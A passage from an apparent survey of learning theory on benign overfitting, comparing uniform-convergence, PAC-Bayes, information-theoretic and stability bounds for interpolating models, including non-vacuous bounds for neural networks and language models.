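The same analysis shows that a well-chosen ridge penalty gives consistency without the condition on n/R(Σ₂), provided that there are few strong directions and the weak ones have little total variance relative to n. If the condition also holds, any sufficiently small penalty gives consistency, so the penalty doesn't have to be tuned.

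For near-interpolators, a small training error can raise the guarantee considerably because the formula adds square roots. If a predictor has the same norm as ŵ and a training error of 0.01σ², the guarantee is 1.21σ². This is tight in the junk-features model, where the worst such predictor reaches 1.21σ² in the limit, because leaving a tenth of the noise's length unfitted frees enough norm to hide a false weight.

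The proved constants are also somewhat better. In the example with five strong directions and 75% confidence, the new theorem applies once there are about 12,000 training examples, compared with about 51,000 for the original. The new theorem still assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear rule for the labels.

### Large bounds where overfitting is harmful

A bound that explains benign overfitting should also be large where interpolation does harm. The standard test case has d inputs of equal variance, with d proportional to n. When d exceeds n, the test risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to

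(1 − n/d)‖w⋆‖² + σ² d/(d − n).

The first term is the signal the interpolator misses because the sample covers only n of the d directions. The second term is the noise level plus the extra error from fitting noise, and it becomes very large when d is only slightly above n.

Zhou and colleagues recovered this limit from their theorem. The simple norm version is too loose here, so they used a local Gaussian width, which measures only the part of the class with excess risk at most r². For ordinary least squares with d below n, that width is about r√d, and the bound becomes

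√(σ² + r²) ≤ √L̂(w) + r√(d/n).

The training error of least squares is about σ²(1 − d/n). At that error, only one r satisfies the inequality, and r² = σ²d/(n − d), the known excess risk. With half as many inputs as examples (d = n/2), the test risk is therefore 2σ².

The simple and local versions compare as follows in one of their simulated settings, where σ² = 0.5 and ‖w⋆‖ = 2. The figures are limits for large n. For comparison, always predicting zero has a risk of 4.5.

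| Inputs per example, d/n | Test risk, matched by the local version | Simple norm version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (least squares) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

At d/n = 1.1, the interpolator does worse than the zero predictor, which ignores the data. At d/n = 2, it beats the zero predictor, but its risk is still far above the Bayes risk of 0.5. The local bound is correct in both cases. The bound would be much weaker evidence for uniform convergence if the method gave small values wherever researchers applied it.

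The agreement holds for the limit but not for the speed of convergence. For d/n fixed below 1, the test risk of least squares typically varies by order σ²/√n, whereas the uniform bound is off by order σ²/n^(1/4). At n = 10,000 these are 0.01σ² and 0.1σ², ignoring constants. Zhou and colleagues proved that no analysis based only on the size of the training error can remove this gap, because some predictors have a training error within the normal range for least squares but a test risk that is higher by order σ²/n^(1/4).

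### Interpolators that use few inputs

Minimising the Euclidean norm works poorly when only a few inputs matter and all have the same variance, because the resulting interpolator spreads the signal over too many weights. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, favours predictors with few non-zero weights. Basis pursuit chooses the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and it recovers a sparse w⋆ exactly from noiseless data if there are enough examples.

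The Gaussian-width theorem holds for any norm. For the ℓ1 norm, the size of an input is its largest coordinate instead of its Euclidean length. Koehler and colleagues applied the theorem to a version of the junk-features model in which each of d junk inputs has variance λ/log d. They proved that basis pursuit is consistent if λ grows more slowly than n and d grows faster than any exponential in n. With 100 examples, even d = eⁿ is about 10⁴³ inputs.

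This requirement comes from the effective rank for the ℓ1 norm, which is the squared typical size of the largest coordinate divided by the largest variance. The effective rank has to be much larger than n, but for d independent Gaussians it is only about 2 log d. Basis pursuit uses at most about n inputs, so it cannot spread the noise as thinly over the junk features as the Euclidean interpolator does.

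With inputs of equal variance, the theorem could show only that the risk approaches that of always predicting zero, again for more than exponentially many inputs. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved a far stronger result for this case. If w⋆ is sparse enough, the excess risk of basis pursuit is

σ²/log(d/n),

up to a relative error of order 1/√log(d/n). The result requires d to be at least of order n log² n and at most exponential in a small multiple of n^(1/5). Basis pursuit is therefore consistent when d = n², for example, which disproved a conjecture by Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer.

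Their proof is itself a uniform bound over interpolators. It first shows that the basis pursuit solution lies within ℓ1 distance B of w⋆, where B² is about σ²n/(2 log(d/n)). It then bounds the risk of every interpolator in that ball. The Gaussian minimax theorem turns the second step into a simpler problem: find the largest ‖v‖² such that the ℓ1 norm of v is at most B and

⟨v, h⟩² ≥ n(σ² + ‖v‖²), approximately,

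where h is a standard Gaussian vector.

Koehler and colleagues had bounded ⟨v, h⟩ at this point by B times the largest coordinate of h. The vector v can reach that bound only by putting all its weight on one coordinate, but then ‖v‖ equals B, which is too large to satisfy the condition. Wang and colleagues instead reduced the problem exactly to a search along a one-dimensional path of vectors, so they tracked both norms at once. With n = 10,000 and d = 100 million, the cruder step gives an excess risk of σ², while the true value is about 0.11σ² to leading order.

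Constants matter even more here than in the Euclidean case. If the estimate of B is too large by a fixed percentage, the argument only gives a bound of order σ² on the excess risk. A relative error of order 1/log(d/n) gives the right rate with the wrong constant, and getting the exact leading term requires reducing the error to order 1/log(d/n)². Wang and colleagues leave open whether every uniform bound requires this precision or only theirs.

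The logarithm also makes basis pursuit's excess risk on noisy data fall so slowly that halving it requires squaring d/n. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) showed that minimising an ℓₚ norm with p between 1 and 2 gives much faster rates, for equal-variance Gaussian inputs of which only one affects the label. For p = 1.1 and d = n², the excess risk falls as about n^(−0.7), and with suitable choices of p and d the rate comes close to 1/n. A smaller p makes the signal easier to recover but makes the interpolator more sensitive to noise.

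The general norm-ball bound also proves consistency in the case with p = 1.1, but it falls only as about n^(−0.18). At a million examples, ignoring constants, the bound's rate gives about 0.08, while the actual error's rate gives about 0.00006. According to Donhauser and colleagues, the bound's rate in their setting is never better than n^(−1/4), for any p and any d that is a fixed power of n. The bound correctly predicts which of these interpolators are consistent but misses the main practical difference between them, which is how fast their errors fall.

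### Nonlinear labels and classification

*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) keeps the inputs Gaussian but drops the assumption that the labels follow a linear rule. The label can be any function of k directions of the input and independent randomness. In one simulation, the label was 1.5x₁ + |x₁| cos x₂ plus noise whose size depended on x₃.

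The proof smooths the loss f by means of its Moreau envelope,

fₛ(ŷ, y) = smallest value over u of f(u, y) + s(u − ŷ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and a smaller s means more smoothing. If C(w) is a high-probability version of the complexity, the theorem says that the expected value of fₛ on fresh data is at most L̂(w) + sC(w)²/n, plus a small correction. For squared loss the envelope is just s/(1 + s) times the loss itself. Dividing by this factor gives

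L(w) ≤ (1 + 1/s) L̂(w) + (1 + s) C(w)²/n,

and the best choice of s turns the right-hand side into (√L̂(w) + C(w)/√n)². The optimistic rate therefore holds without a linear rule for the labels.

Benign overfitting then means only that the minimum-norm interpolator's risk approaches the lowest risk of any linear predictor, which can be well above the Bayes risk if the true rule is nonlinear. The conditions are otherwise the familiar ones, with the requirement that k/n tends to zero.

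The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ)², has the same property under smoothing. It is zero when a classifier gives the correct label a score of at least 1, so the maximum-margin classifier, suitably scaled, has zero training loss. The same proof shows that this classifier approaches the lowest possible squared hinge loss under the benign overfitting conditions. In some settings, including noisy ones, minimising this loss also minimises the misclassification rate.

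This is consistent with the failure of classical margin bounds, because a classifier can have a low error rate and a high squared hinge loss. In the example of Glasgow and colleagues with κ = 1/8, the maximum-margin classifier gives new inputs about a ninth of the score it gives training examples. When scaled so that training examples score 1, it has a squared hinge loss on new data of about (1 − 1/9)², or 0.79, although it misclassifies only about 4 inputs in 100,000. Even a perfect bound on the squared hinge loss would therefore be uninformative about the error rate. The example also violates one of the conditions for benign overfitting, which requires ‖w♯‖² times the variance of the weak directions to be small relative to n, where w♯ minimises the expected loss. Here the ratio is 1/κ = 8.

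### Which loss an interpolator minimises

In Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, the envelope is no longer necessary. The result needs only a loss whose square root has slope at most √H as the prediction changes. Up to small corrections,

L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + √H · C(w)/√n)².

If a loss has bounded slope, complexity limits the difference between test risk and training error. The optimistic rate is the corresponding bound for losses whose square root has bounded slope, and it limits the difference between the square roots of test risk and training error. For squared loss, the square root is |ŷ − y|, which has slope at most 1, so H is 1.

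The broader class includes losses with corners, such as (|ŷ| − y)² for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from magnitudes alone. Zhou and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm interpolator overfits benignly there too, under the usual conditions. However, computing this interpolator is not always feasible.

A predictor that fits the training data exactly has zero error under many losses at once, but those losses usually have different minimisers on fresh data, so an interpolator can typically be consistent for only one of them. For example, a single ReLU unit outputs max(ŷ, 0), where ŷ is ⟨w, x⟩ plus a constant. If all labels are positive, fitting them means setting ŷ = y, so the interpolator is the same as in linear regression. It therefore approaches the best linear fit to the labels rather than the best ReLU fit.

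When some labels are exactly zero, any negative ŷ fits them, so the norm needed to interpolate is smaller. Calculating that norm shows how well the interpolator learns and also what it learns, because it identifies the right loss, which is (ŷ − y)² for positive labels and max(ŷ, 0)² for zero labels.

The method also works for matrix sensing, where the unknown weights form a d₁ × d₂ matrix of low rank r and each measurement is a noisy inner product with a random matrix. The interpolator minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It is consistent if r(d₁ + d₂)/n, n/(d₁d₂) and d₁/d₂ all tend to zero. Zhou and colleagues give the example of fixed rank with d₁ of order n^(1/2) and d₂ of order n^(2/3). Convergence can be very slow, because the error bound contains the term √(d₁/d₂), which is about 0.3 for a million measurements of a 1,000 × 10,000 matrix. Zhou and colleagues suspect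 that the condition on d₁/d₂ may be unnecessary.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

In simulations, the formulas often work for non-Gaussian inputs. For instance, Wang and colleagues' prediction matched the measured risk for coin-flip and log-normal inputs at n = 400. Researchers have also proved universality results, which show that some models have the same errors in the limit as they would with Gaussian inputs of the same covariance. Koehler and colleagues expected a version of their norm-ball bound to hold for non-Gaussian data.

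Zhou and colleagues found a limit to this, using a model based on work by Ohad Shamir. The informative inputs x_S are Gaussian, and the junk inputs are h(x_S)·z, where h is a function and z is an independent Gaussian vector. The two groups are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix doesn't show that the junk inputs depend on the informative ones.

When the junk inputs are scaled by h(x_S), absorbing a residual e at a training point adds an amount proportional to e²/h(x_S)² to the squared junk norm. This amount is smaller where the junk inputs are larger, so the minimum-norm interpolator gives those points less weight. It minimises the expected value of the squared error divided by h², rather than the expected squared error. A uniform bound with leading constant 1 still holds for this reweighted loss.

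The Gaussian formula can be false for the ordinary squared error. This happens with one informative input x₁ of variance 1, h = 1 + |x₁| and the label y = h². The lowest squared error of any linear predictor is E[h⁴], which is about 19.6, but the formula based on the covariance gives the minimum-norm interpolator an impossibly low guarantee of (E[h²])², or about 12.9.

The formula fails because the length of the junk vector varies from one input to the next, however many junk features there are. For Gaussian junk with the same covariance, the length would hardly vary. The counterexample rules out using the mean of ‖x‖² in such cases. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro first conjectured the norm-ball formula. In the version Koehler and colleagues state, a high-probability bound on ‖x‖² may replace the mean, and the counterexample does not rule out that looser version.

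### Random features

In a random-features model, the inputs pass through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear activation, and only the output weights are trained. The model is a simplified two-layer network, and its features are not Gaussian. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) compares ordinary uniform convergence, uniform convergence of interpolators and the test risk in this model.

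They drew d-dimensional inputs uniformly from a sphere, with labels that were linear in the input plus noise of variance σ². The number of examples, n, and the number of features both grew in proportion to d. They derived exact limits for the largest gap between test risk and training error in a norm ball, the largest test risk of any interpolator in the same ball, and the test risk of the minimum-norm interpolator. The table shows how these limits depend on n/d when there are very many features. For noisy labels, it gives the amount above σ².

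| Quantity | Noisy labels | Noiseless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the norm ball | grows as (n/d)^0.5 | falls as (n/d)^(−0.5) |
| Worst interpolator in the ball | stays constant | falls as (n/d)^(−1) |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | falls as (n/d)^(−1) | falls as (n/d)^(−2) |

The growth in the first row has the same cause as in the junk-features model. With noisy labels, the squared norm needed to interpolate grows in proportion to n/d, and the gap is roughly the squared radius divided by √(n/d). This gap is one-sided, so a one-sided bound over the norm ball fails in this model too.

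The second row does not show that uniform convergence of interpolators is too weak to prove consistency, because Yang and colleagues chose balls whose squared radius exceeds the minimum by a fixed factor, 1.5 in their figures. In the junk-features model, the worst interpolator in such a ball has a risk of 1.5σ² in the limit, whereas a slightly smaller ball gives a bound that tends to σ². The minimum squared norm grows with n, so a fixed factor leaves more and more extra norm for false weights. Koehler and colleagues made this objection and noted that the excess might vanish if the factor approached 1.

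Proving consistency would require an estimate of the minimum norm accurate enough to bring the factor close to 1, like the one Koehler and colleagues found for Gaussian regression. The comparison by Yang and colleagues does not show whether such an estimate exists for random features.

The powers in the table come from fitting straight lines to numerical values of the exact formulas. The formulas depend on two assumptions about random matrices that Yang and colleagues believe but did not prove.

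### Neural networks with trained hidden layers

The Gaussian minimax theorem is hard to apply to networks because it compares problems in which each training input contributes a single number ⟨w, x⟩, whereas an ordinary hidden layer produces a vector. In their work on Moreau envelopes, Zhou and colleagues gave this as the reason their method did not cover two-layer networks or problems with more than two classes.

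The work on square-root-Lipschitz losses gets around the obstacle for one special architecture. All N hidden units share the same input weights w and differ only in their thresholds bᵢ and output weights aᵢ:

a₁ max(⟨w, x⟩ − b₁, 0) + … + a_N max(⟨w, x⟩ − b_N, 0).

The network is then a piecewise linear function of the single number ⟨w, x⟩. If the units are sorted by threshold, the network's slope after the j-th threshold is a₁ + … + aⱼ. Zhou and colleagues proved the optimistic rate with complexity ‖w‖ times the steepest slope. The bound holds for all such networks at once, even when training changes both layers, and its leading constant is 1.

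It does require the fourth root of the mean fourth power of the loss to be at most a constant times the mean loss. This condition holds automatically for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise. It excludes networks that are accurate on almost every input but badly wrong on a few, as the classifiers in several of the impossibility proofs were. Proving benign overfitting for networks would also require calculating the smallest complexity at which they can fit noisy labels.

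Bounds for more realistic networks lose the exact constant. Li and colleagues covered deep ReLU networks by applying Rademacher complexity to a class that contains every set of weights gradient descent passes through. Before they assume any margin, their bound on the test risk is of order L⁴F/n up to logarithms, where L is the depth. F combines the squared distance from the initial weights to some reference network with three times the product of that network's expected loss, the step size and the number of steps.

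F stays small when the labels are clean and separable. If they are noisy, every network's expected loss exceeds some positive constant, so F grows with training time. Once the step size times the number of steps is comparable to n, the bound no longer falls as data are added. It can therefore cover a network whose training stops early, but it cannot show that a network trained until it fits the noise has test risk close to the Bayes risk.

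Glasgow and colleagues and the 2023 work on KKT conditions both give guarantees for interpolating classifiers, and these guarantees also cover many predictors fitting the same sample. Unlike the Gaussian-width theorem, neither derives the test risk from a complexity measure with an exact constant. Koehler and colleagues described extending their method to deep networks as a remaining challenge.

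## Whether data-dependent tools do better on noisy data

No one has yet proved a bound with an exact constant for ordinary neural networks. Many researchers have turned instead to tools that use more information about the training sample or the algorithm. Some of these tools give informative guarantees for real networks. Most work poorly for models that interpolate noisy data, because fitted noise is information about the sample and the bounds grow with that information.

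### What "data-dependent" can mean

A bound is data-dependent in the weakest sense if it is evaluated at the learned weights. Margin bounds are an example, because the formula covers a fixed class and the sample only supplies its inputs. Gastpar and colleagues argue that norm, path-norm and sharpness bounds and some compression bounds also belong in this group, though they accept that other researchers classify them differently. Their theorem rules out uniform tightness for the whole group.

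A tool is data-dependent in a stronger sense when the hypothesis class itself depends on the sample. Examples are the set of interpolators of the sample and the set of weights that training passes through. A proof can also analyse the algorithm directly, for instance by bounding how much its output changes when one training example changes.

### The main inequalities

PAC-Bayes bounds concern a random predictor. Before seeing the data, we fix a prior P, a probability distribution over predictors. Training then produces a second distribution Q, the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, as the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over predictors f drawn from Q. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

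average test risk ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

The idea of the proof is to start from predictors that do not depend on the data. For a fixed f, the expected value of exp(t · gap) is at most exp(t²/(8n)) for every t > 0, and the same holds on average over P. Replacing P by Q then costs at most the divergence:

average of t · gap under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(t · gap) under P).

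Dividing by t and choosing t well gives the square root.

Model compression is a special case. If a code fixed in advance describes the learned predictor in b bits, the divergence becomes b ln 2 + 2 ln b. Sample compression applies when we can rebuild the predictor from only k of the training examples, as we can rebuild a support vector machine from its support vectors. The other n − k examples then act as a test set, with a correction because the algorithm chose the k examples after seeing the data. If C(n, k) is the number of possible choices,

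test risk ≤ error on the other examples + √((ln C(n, k) + smaller terms)/(2(n − k))).

Mutual information, I, is the average amount that the learned predictor reveals about the sample, here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It comes from the PAC-Bayes argument if we average over samples and take the algorithm's average output distribution as the prior. The result is

expected gap ≤ √(I/(2n)).

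An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example never changes its loss at any point by more than β. Its expected generalisation gap is then at most β.

### How much information fitted noise carries

Suppose a fixed rule determines binary labels, and noise then flips each label independently with probability 10%. The Bayes risk is 0.10. A consistent classifier that fits every noisy label has zero training error and a test risk close to 0.10, so its generalisation gap is also close to 0.10.

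Anyone who has this classifier and the training inputs can read off all n labels, including which ones are wrong. The uncertainty in one flip is

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325 nats,

so the classifier carries at least 0.325n nats about the sample. The mutual-information bound is therefore at least √(0.325/2), or about 0.40, however large n is.

No choice of prior avoids this in PAC-Bayes. Under any prior, the probabilities of fitting each labelling of the training inputs add up to 1. There are about e^(0.325n) typical noise patterns, so the prior must give nearly all of them a probability of about e^(−0.325n) or less. A posterior that always fits the actual pattern then has a divergence from the prior of at least about 0.325n nats. Training the prior on part of the sample does not help. If m examples remain for the bound, their noise contributes 0.325m nats, but the formula now divides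 by m instead of n, so the ratio is unchanged.

The square root makes the bound looser than necessary. When the training error is zero, a sharper PAC-Bayes inequality bounds −ln(1 − test risk) by the divergence divided by n, plus a vanishing term. This lowers the floor from 0.40 to 0.28, which is still almost three times the true gap.

| Labels flipped | True gap of a consistent classifier | Nats per example | Floor, square-root form | Floor, sharper form |
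|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

At 20% noise, the square-root form guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Compression has similar limits. A code for the classifier needs at least 0.47 bits per example on average, which again gives a bound of 0.40. In sample compression, k examples and their labels must determine all n labels. Counting the possibilities shows that k must be at least about 7.7% of n, so the bound is at least 0.38. The obvious scheme, which stores the examples with flipped labels, needs 10% of n and gives 0.42.

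The problem is worse in regression. Labels are real numbers, so a predictor that reproduces them exactly carries infinite information about them. Even a predictor with a training error of 0.01σ² on Gaussian noise of variance σ² carries at least 2.3 nats of information about the labels per example.

The floor disappears only when the model stops fitting the noise. If a classifier gets 5% of the noisy training labels wrong, its guarantee is still at least 0.30, including training error. A classifier that follows the true rule gets 10% wrong, but it need not carry any information about which labels were flipped, so its guarantee can approach 0.10.

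This floor is separate from the two-sided failure that also affects standard PAC-Bayes bounds in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, which has no label noise. The label-noise calculation does not use a two-sided inequality or assume a symmetric distribution.

One information measure, conditional mutual information, avoids the floor. To define it, we draw 2n examples in pairs, train on one randomly chosen member of each pair, and measure only what the result reveals about those choices. Suppose we look only at the classifier's errors. An interpolator makes no error on the member it trained on, so an error reveals the choice, which is worth ln 2 nats, and two correct answers reveal nothing. The information per pair is therefore exactly ln 2 times the test error. But calculating it requires the errors on the unused half, which amounts to a hold-out test. *Bound to Disagree* accordingly lists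 information-theoretic bounds among those that need additional labelled data.

### Stability and the example that was removed

The classical stability argument rests on an exact identity. Let f be the predictor trained on the sample, and let f⁽ⁱ⁾ be the one trained after replacing the i-th example zᵢ with a fresh draw. Since f⁽ⁱ⁾ never saw zᵢ, its expected loss there is the expected test risk. Hence

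expected gap = average over i of E[loss of f⁽ⁱ⁾ at zᵢ − loss of f at zᵢ].

The right-hand side is the average replace-one stability. For an interpolator the second loss is zero, so average stability equals expected test risk. That risk cannot fall below 0.10 in the classification example or below σ² in regression, and the uniform constant β is at least as large. The usual strategy of proving that β tends to zero therefore cannot work for interpolators of noisy data, however well they predict.

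In the junk-features model, replacing one training example changes the interpolator's prediction much more at the removed input than at a typical fresh input, and average stability depends only on the removed inputs. With n = 10,000, λ = 100, five informative inputs and σ² = 1, the prediction changes by about 0.0003 at a typical fresh input and by about 1 at the removed input, because the interpolator no longer reproduces the noise there.

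A stability proof of consistency would therefore need the exact constant σ², as a uniform convergence proof does. The identity gives that constant, but only by restating the test risk. A weaker notion of stability requires only that the test risk change little when we remove several examples. The minimum-norm interpolator easily satisfies this condition in this model. In practice, this stability means we can set some examples aside, train on the rest and measure the error on those set aside.

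### Sets of predictors that depend on the sample

A learning algorithm visits only a small part of the space of possible weights. The survey by Leroux and colleagues organises several recent bounds on the worst gap over that part, and almost all of them share one template:

worst gap ≲ √((complexity of the set + dependence on the sample + log(1/δ))/n).

The first term describes the shape of the set. Some bounds count the small balls needed to cover it, and others use its fractal dimension. Newer bounds use the sequence of weights that training passes through, treating each step's weights as a point. One measure joins these points with the shortest possible network of lines and adds up the line lengths, each raised to a power, so tightly clustered points contribute little. Another, called positive magnitude, estimates how many points look distinct at a given scale.

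The second term accounts for the set's dependence on the data. PAC-Bayes can supply this term, with the prior and posterior as distributions over sets instead of single predictors. The bounds for training paths use total mutual information, which is never smaller than ordinary mutual information. Leroux and colleagues call these terms essentially intractable for standard optimisers on deep networks.

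For noisy interpolation, a lower bound on the term is enough to show that it is too large. When 10% of the labels are wrong, the term is at least 0.325 nats per example for any path that ends at an interpolator. The published path bounds are 3 times the square root of half this term, so they are at least 1.21 even if the shape of the path adds nothing. That is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1.

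The most recent work in the survey replaces the information term with a stability constant β. Its bounds on the expected worst gap are all at least 2β^(1/3). If the set contains only the final interpolator, β is at least 0.10 and the bounds are at least 0.93, which is worse than guessing. The bounds could only fall to the true gap of 0.10 if β were at most 0.000125. The survey recommends stability when the information term can't be controlled, but both approaches fail for models that interpolate noisy data.

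*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines stability with Rademacher complexity to derive a bound for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its loss path kernel sums the product of the loss gradients at two data points over training. The final loss at any point is its initial loss minus the average kernel value between that point and the training examples. If different training sets produce similar kernels, training can reach only a small class of functions, and the bound takes the classical form for kernel machines. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the bound correlates well with the true generalisation gap.

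The similarity between kernels comes from stability. If the loss has slope at most G and curvature at most H, replacing one example moves the weights after training time t by at most

- 2Gt/n for convex losses;
- (2G/(Hn))(e^(Ht) − 1) for non-convex losses.

Both fall as 1/n when t is fixed. But the replace-one identity shows that t must grow with n if the model is to fit 10% label noise with G and H constant. For convex losses, t must be at least 0.05n/G². For non-convex losses, e^(Ht) must grow in proportion to n, and the guaranteed difference between kernels then grows as √n instead of shrinking. The theory therefore applies before the model fits the noise, but its guarantees no longer hold by the time the training error reaches zero.

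Uniform convergence of interpolators also uses a class that depends on the sample, but its bound has no information term, so data dependence is not in itself the obstacle. It relies on bad predictors being unlikely to reach zero training error. The bounds in the survey instead treat the class as a random set and include a term for all the information that set contains about the sample.

### Non-vacuous bounds for trained networks

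Data-dependent tools have done better on data with little label noise. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, trace the development from 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network on MNIST by searching for the posterior that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. That bound covers a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random, and not a network with fixed weights. Later PAC-Bayes work extended to convolutional networks with up to 20 layers, mostly with the same restriction.

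*Bound to Disagree*, by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, gives error guarantees for ordinary networks without changing them. It bounds the error of a simpler surrogate and adds an upper limit on how often the surrogate's predictions differ from the network's on unlabelled inputs kept out of training. The table gives the guarantees at 99% confidence for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

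| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate by model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate by sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Surrogate by PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Than and Phan's bound, no surrogate | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Norm-based bound, no surrogate | 3 × 10⁸% | 4 × 10²¹% |

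Random guessing gives an error of 90% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so Than and Phan's bound is almost trivial on MNIST and vacuous on CIFAR-10. The best surrogate bound comes from a network trained on a random subset, because the labelled examples left out of training can then be used as a test set.

The other surrogates also rely heavily on held-out data. For PAC-Bayes, Bazinet and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on part of the data and centred the prior on it. The posterior then moved by only 4.68 nats on MNIST and 1.62 on CIFAR-10, whereas fitting 10% label noise on the remaining MNIST images would take more than 10,000 nats. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate improved little, if at all, after its initial training. The bounds are valid, but in these cases most of the learning happened before the part of training they measure.

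Bazinet and colleagues took the roughly 9,000 images in the unlabelled CIFAR-10 set from the labelled training data. If they had used the labels, an ordinary test-set bound would have been about 6.4%. Their method is therefore most useful where new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

It could also handle noisy interpolation, although they did not test this. For example, a surrogate that ignores the flipped labels might have a training error of 0.10 on 40,000 examples and a divergence of 5 nats. If it disagrees with the interpolator on 1% of 10,000 fresh inputs, the interpolator's test risk is at most about 0.13. This bound is well below the floor of 0.28 for direct PAC-Bayes because the fresh inputs show that the memorised noise rarely affects predictions.

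### Bounds for language models

The best-known bounds for language models use compression. Lotfi and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to a small random subspace of a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) and stored the result in few bits. With quantisation, which rounds weights to a few possible values, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2. Than and Phan point out that the LLaMA 2 guarantee covers versions with 2-bit weights and need not hold for the original model.

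Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models to classify Amazon reviews, then used compressed surrogates of about 2 kilobytes to bound the loss of the unmodified models. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the larger model, the bound was 0.152 and the measured loss was 0.010, so the bound was still informative but much looser.

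For text prediction, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the active features in a sparse dictionary rather than the number of parameters. The table gives losses in bits per token, with a calibration set of 200,000.

| Model | Training loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

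A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to choosing evenly among about 29,000 tokens, and a loss of 7.37 bits to choosing among about 165. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its guarantee is only slightly better than guessing. With a calibration set of 32,000, GPT-2's bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous, while Gemma's rises to 15.42 bits but remains non-vacuous. Both models are small by current standards.

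Other work bounds only what changes during adaptation. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to optimised prompts, where the model's weights stay fixed. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a complexity term of 216 nats under a uniform prior. With 1,000 examples, this puts the bound about 0.33 above the training error, so a prior that favours plausible prompts can make the bound much tighter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the search for such bounds to models that learn from automatically checkable answers.

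None of these results tests benign overfitting. The text models have training losses far above zero, and a 20-token prompt cannot store the 325 nats of noise in 1,000 labels when 10% of them are wrong. The guarantees are possible because the models, or the parts that the bounds measure, do not memorise the noise.

### A stability boundary for interpolating models

Two proposals from 2026 try to explain interpolation by following the whole course of training. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Ronald Katende compares two training runs with the same random choices, on samples that differ in one example. If the distance between the two predictors after step t is Δₜ, the framework requires numbers aₜ and bₜ with

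Δₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜΔₜ + bₜ.

The factor aₜ measures how much a step enlarges or shrinks an existing difference, and bₜ is the difference the step adds. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the final distance, and Katende calls this bound a stability certificate. The first theorem shows that the expected generalisation gap is at most the average certificate times a constant that converts distances between predictors into differences in loss. The proof is sound. It assumes that both runs start from the same predictor and that the chosen distance controls the loss at every point.

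The second theorem states that some benign interpolators cannot have small certificates. Katende's proof assumes that replacing an example disturbs the predictor in a suitable direction, but does not derive this from the regression model. For bounded losses, a similar conclusion follows from the first theorem. With 10% label noise and zero training error, the expected gap is at least 0.10. The certificate times the conversion constant must therefore be at least 0.05 on at least 5% of samples, because otherwise the expected gap would be below 0.10.

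This argument applies to every interpolator of noisy labels. The certificate is large for both harmful and benign interpolators, so its size does not distinguish them. Katende's boundary separates cases that stability can explain from cases that it cannot, and noisy interpolation is always in the second group.

The experiments do not include a benign interpolator. They use linear regression with 256 examples, 512 inputs and noise variance 0.0625. Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent ended with training errors of about 0.065, so they had not fitted the noise. Adam nearly interpolated, but its test error was 0.22, more than three times the noise variance. Its certificate was 28.3, compared with 0.022 for gradient descent. Shuffling the labels left gradient descent's test error unchanged at 0.060, which suggests there was hardly any signal to learn.

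### Noise in directions that test data do not reach

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, propose that training confines label noise to where it cannot affect predictions on any test input. They treat the errors on the n training examples as one vector and ask which of its directions training can change. The directions along which training reduced the loss form the signal channel, and the rest form the reservoir.

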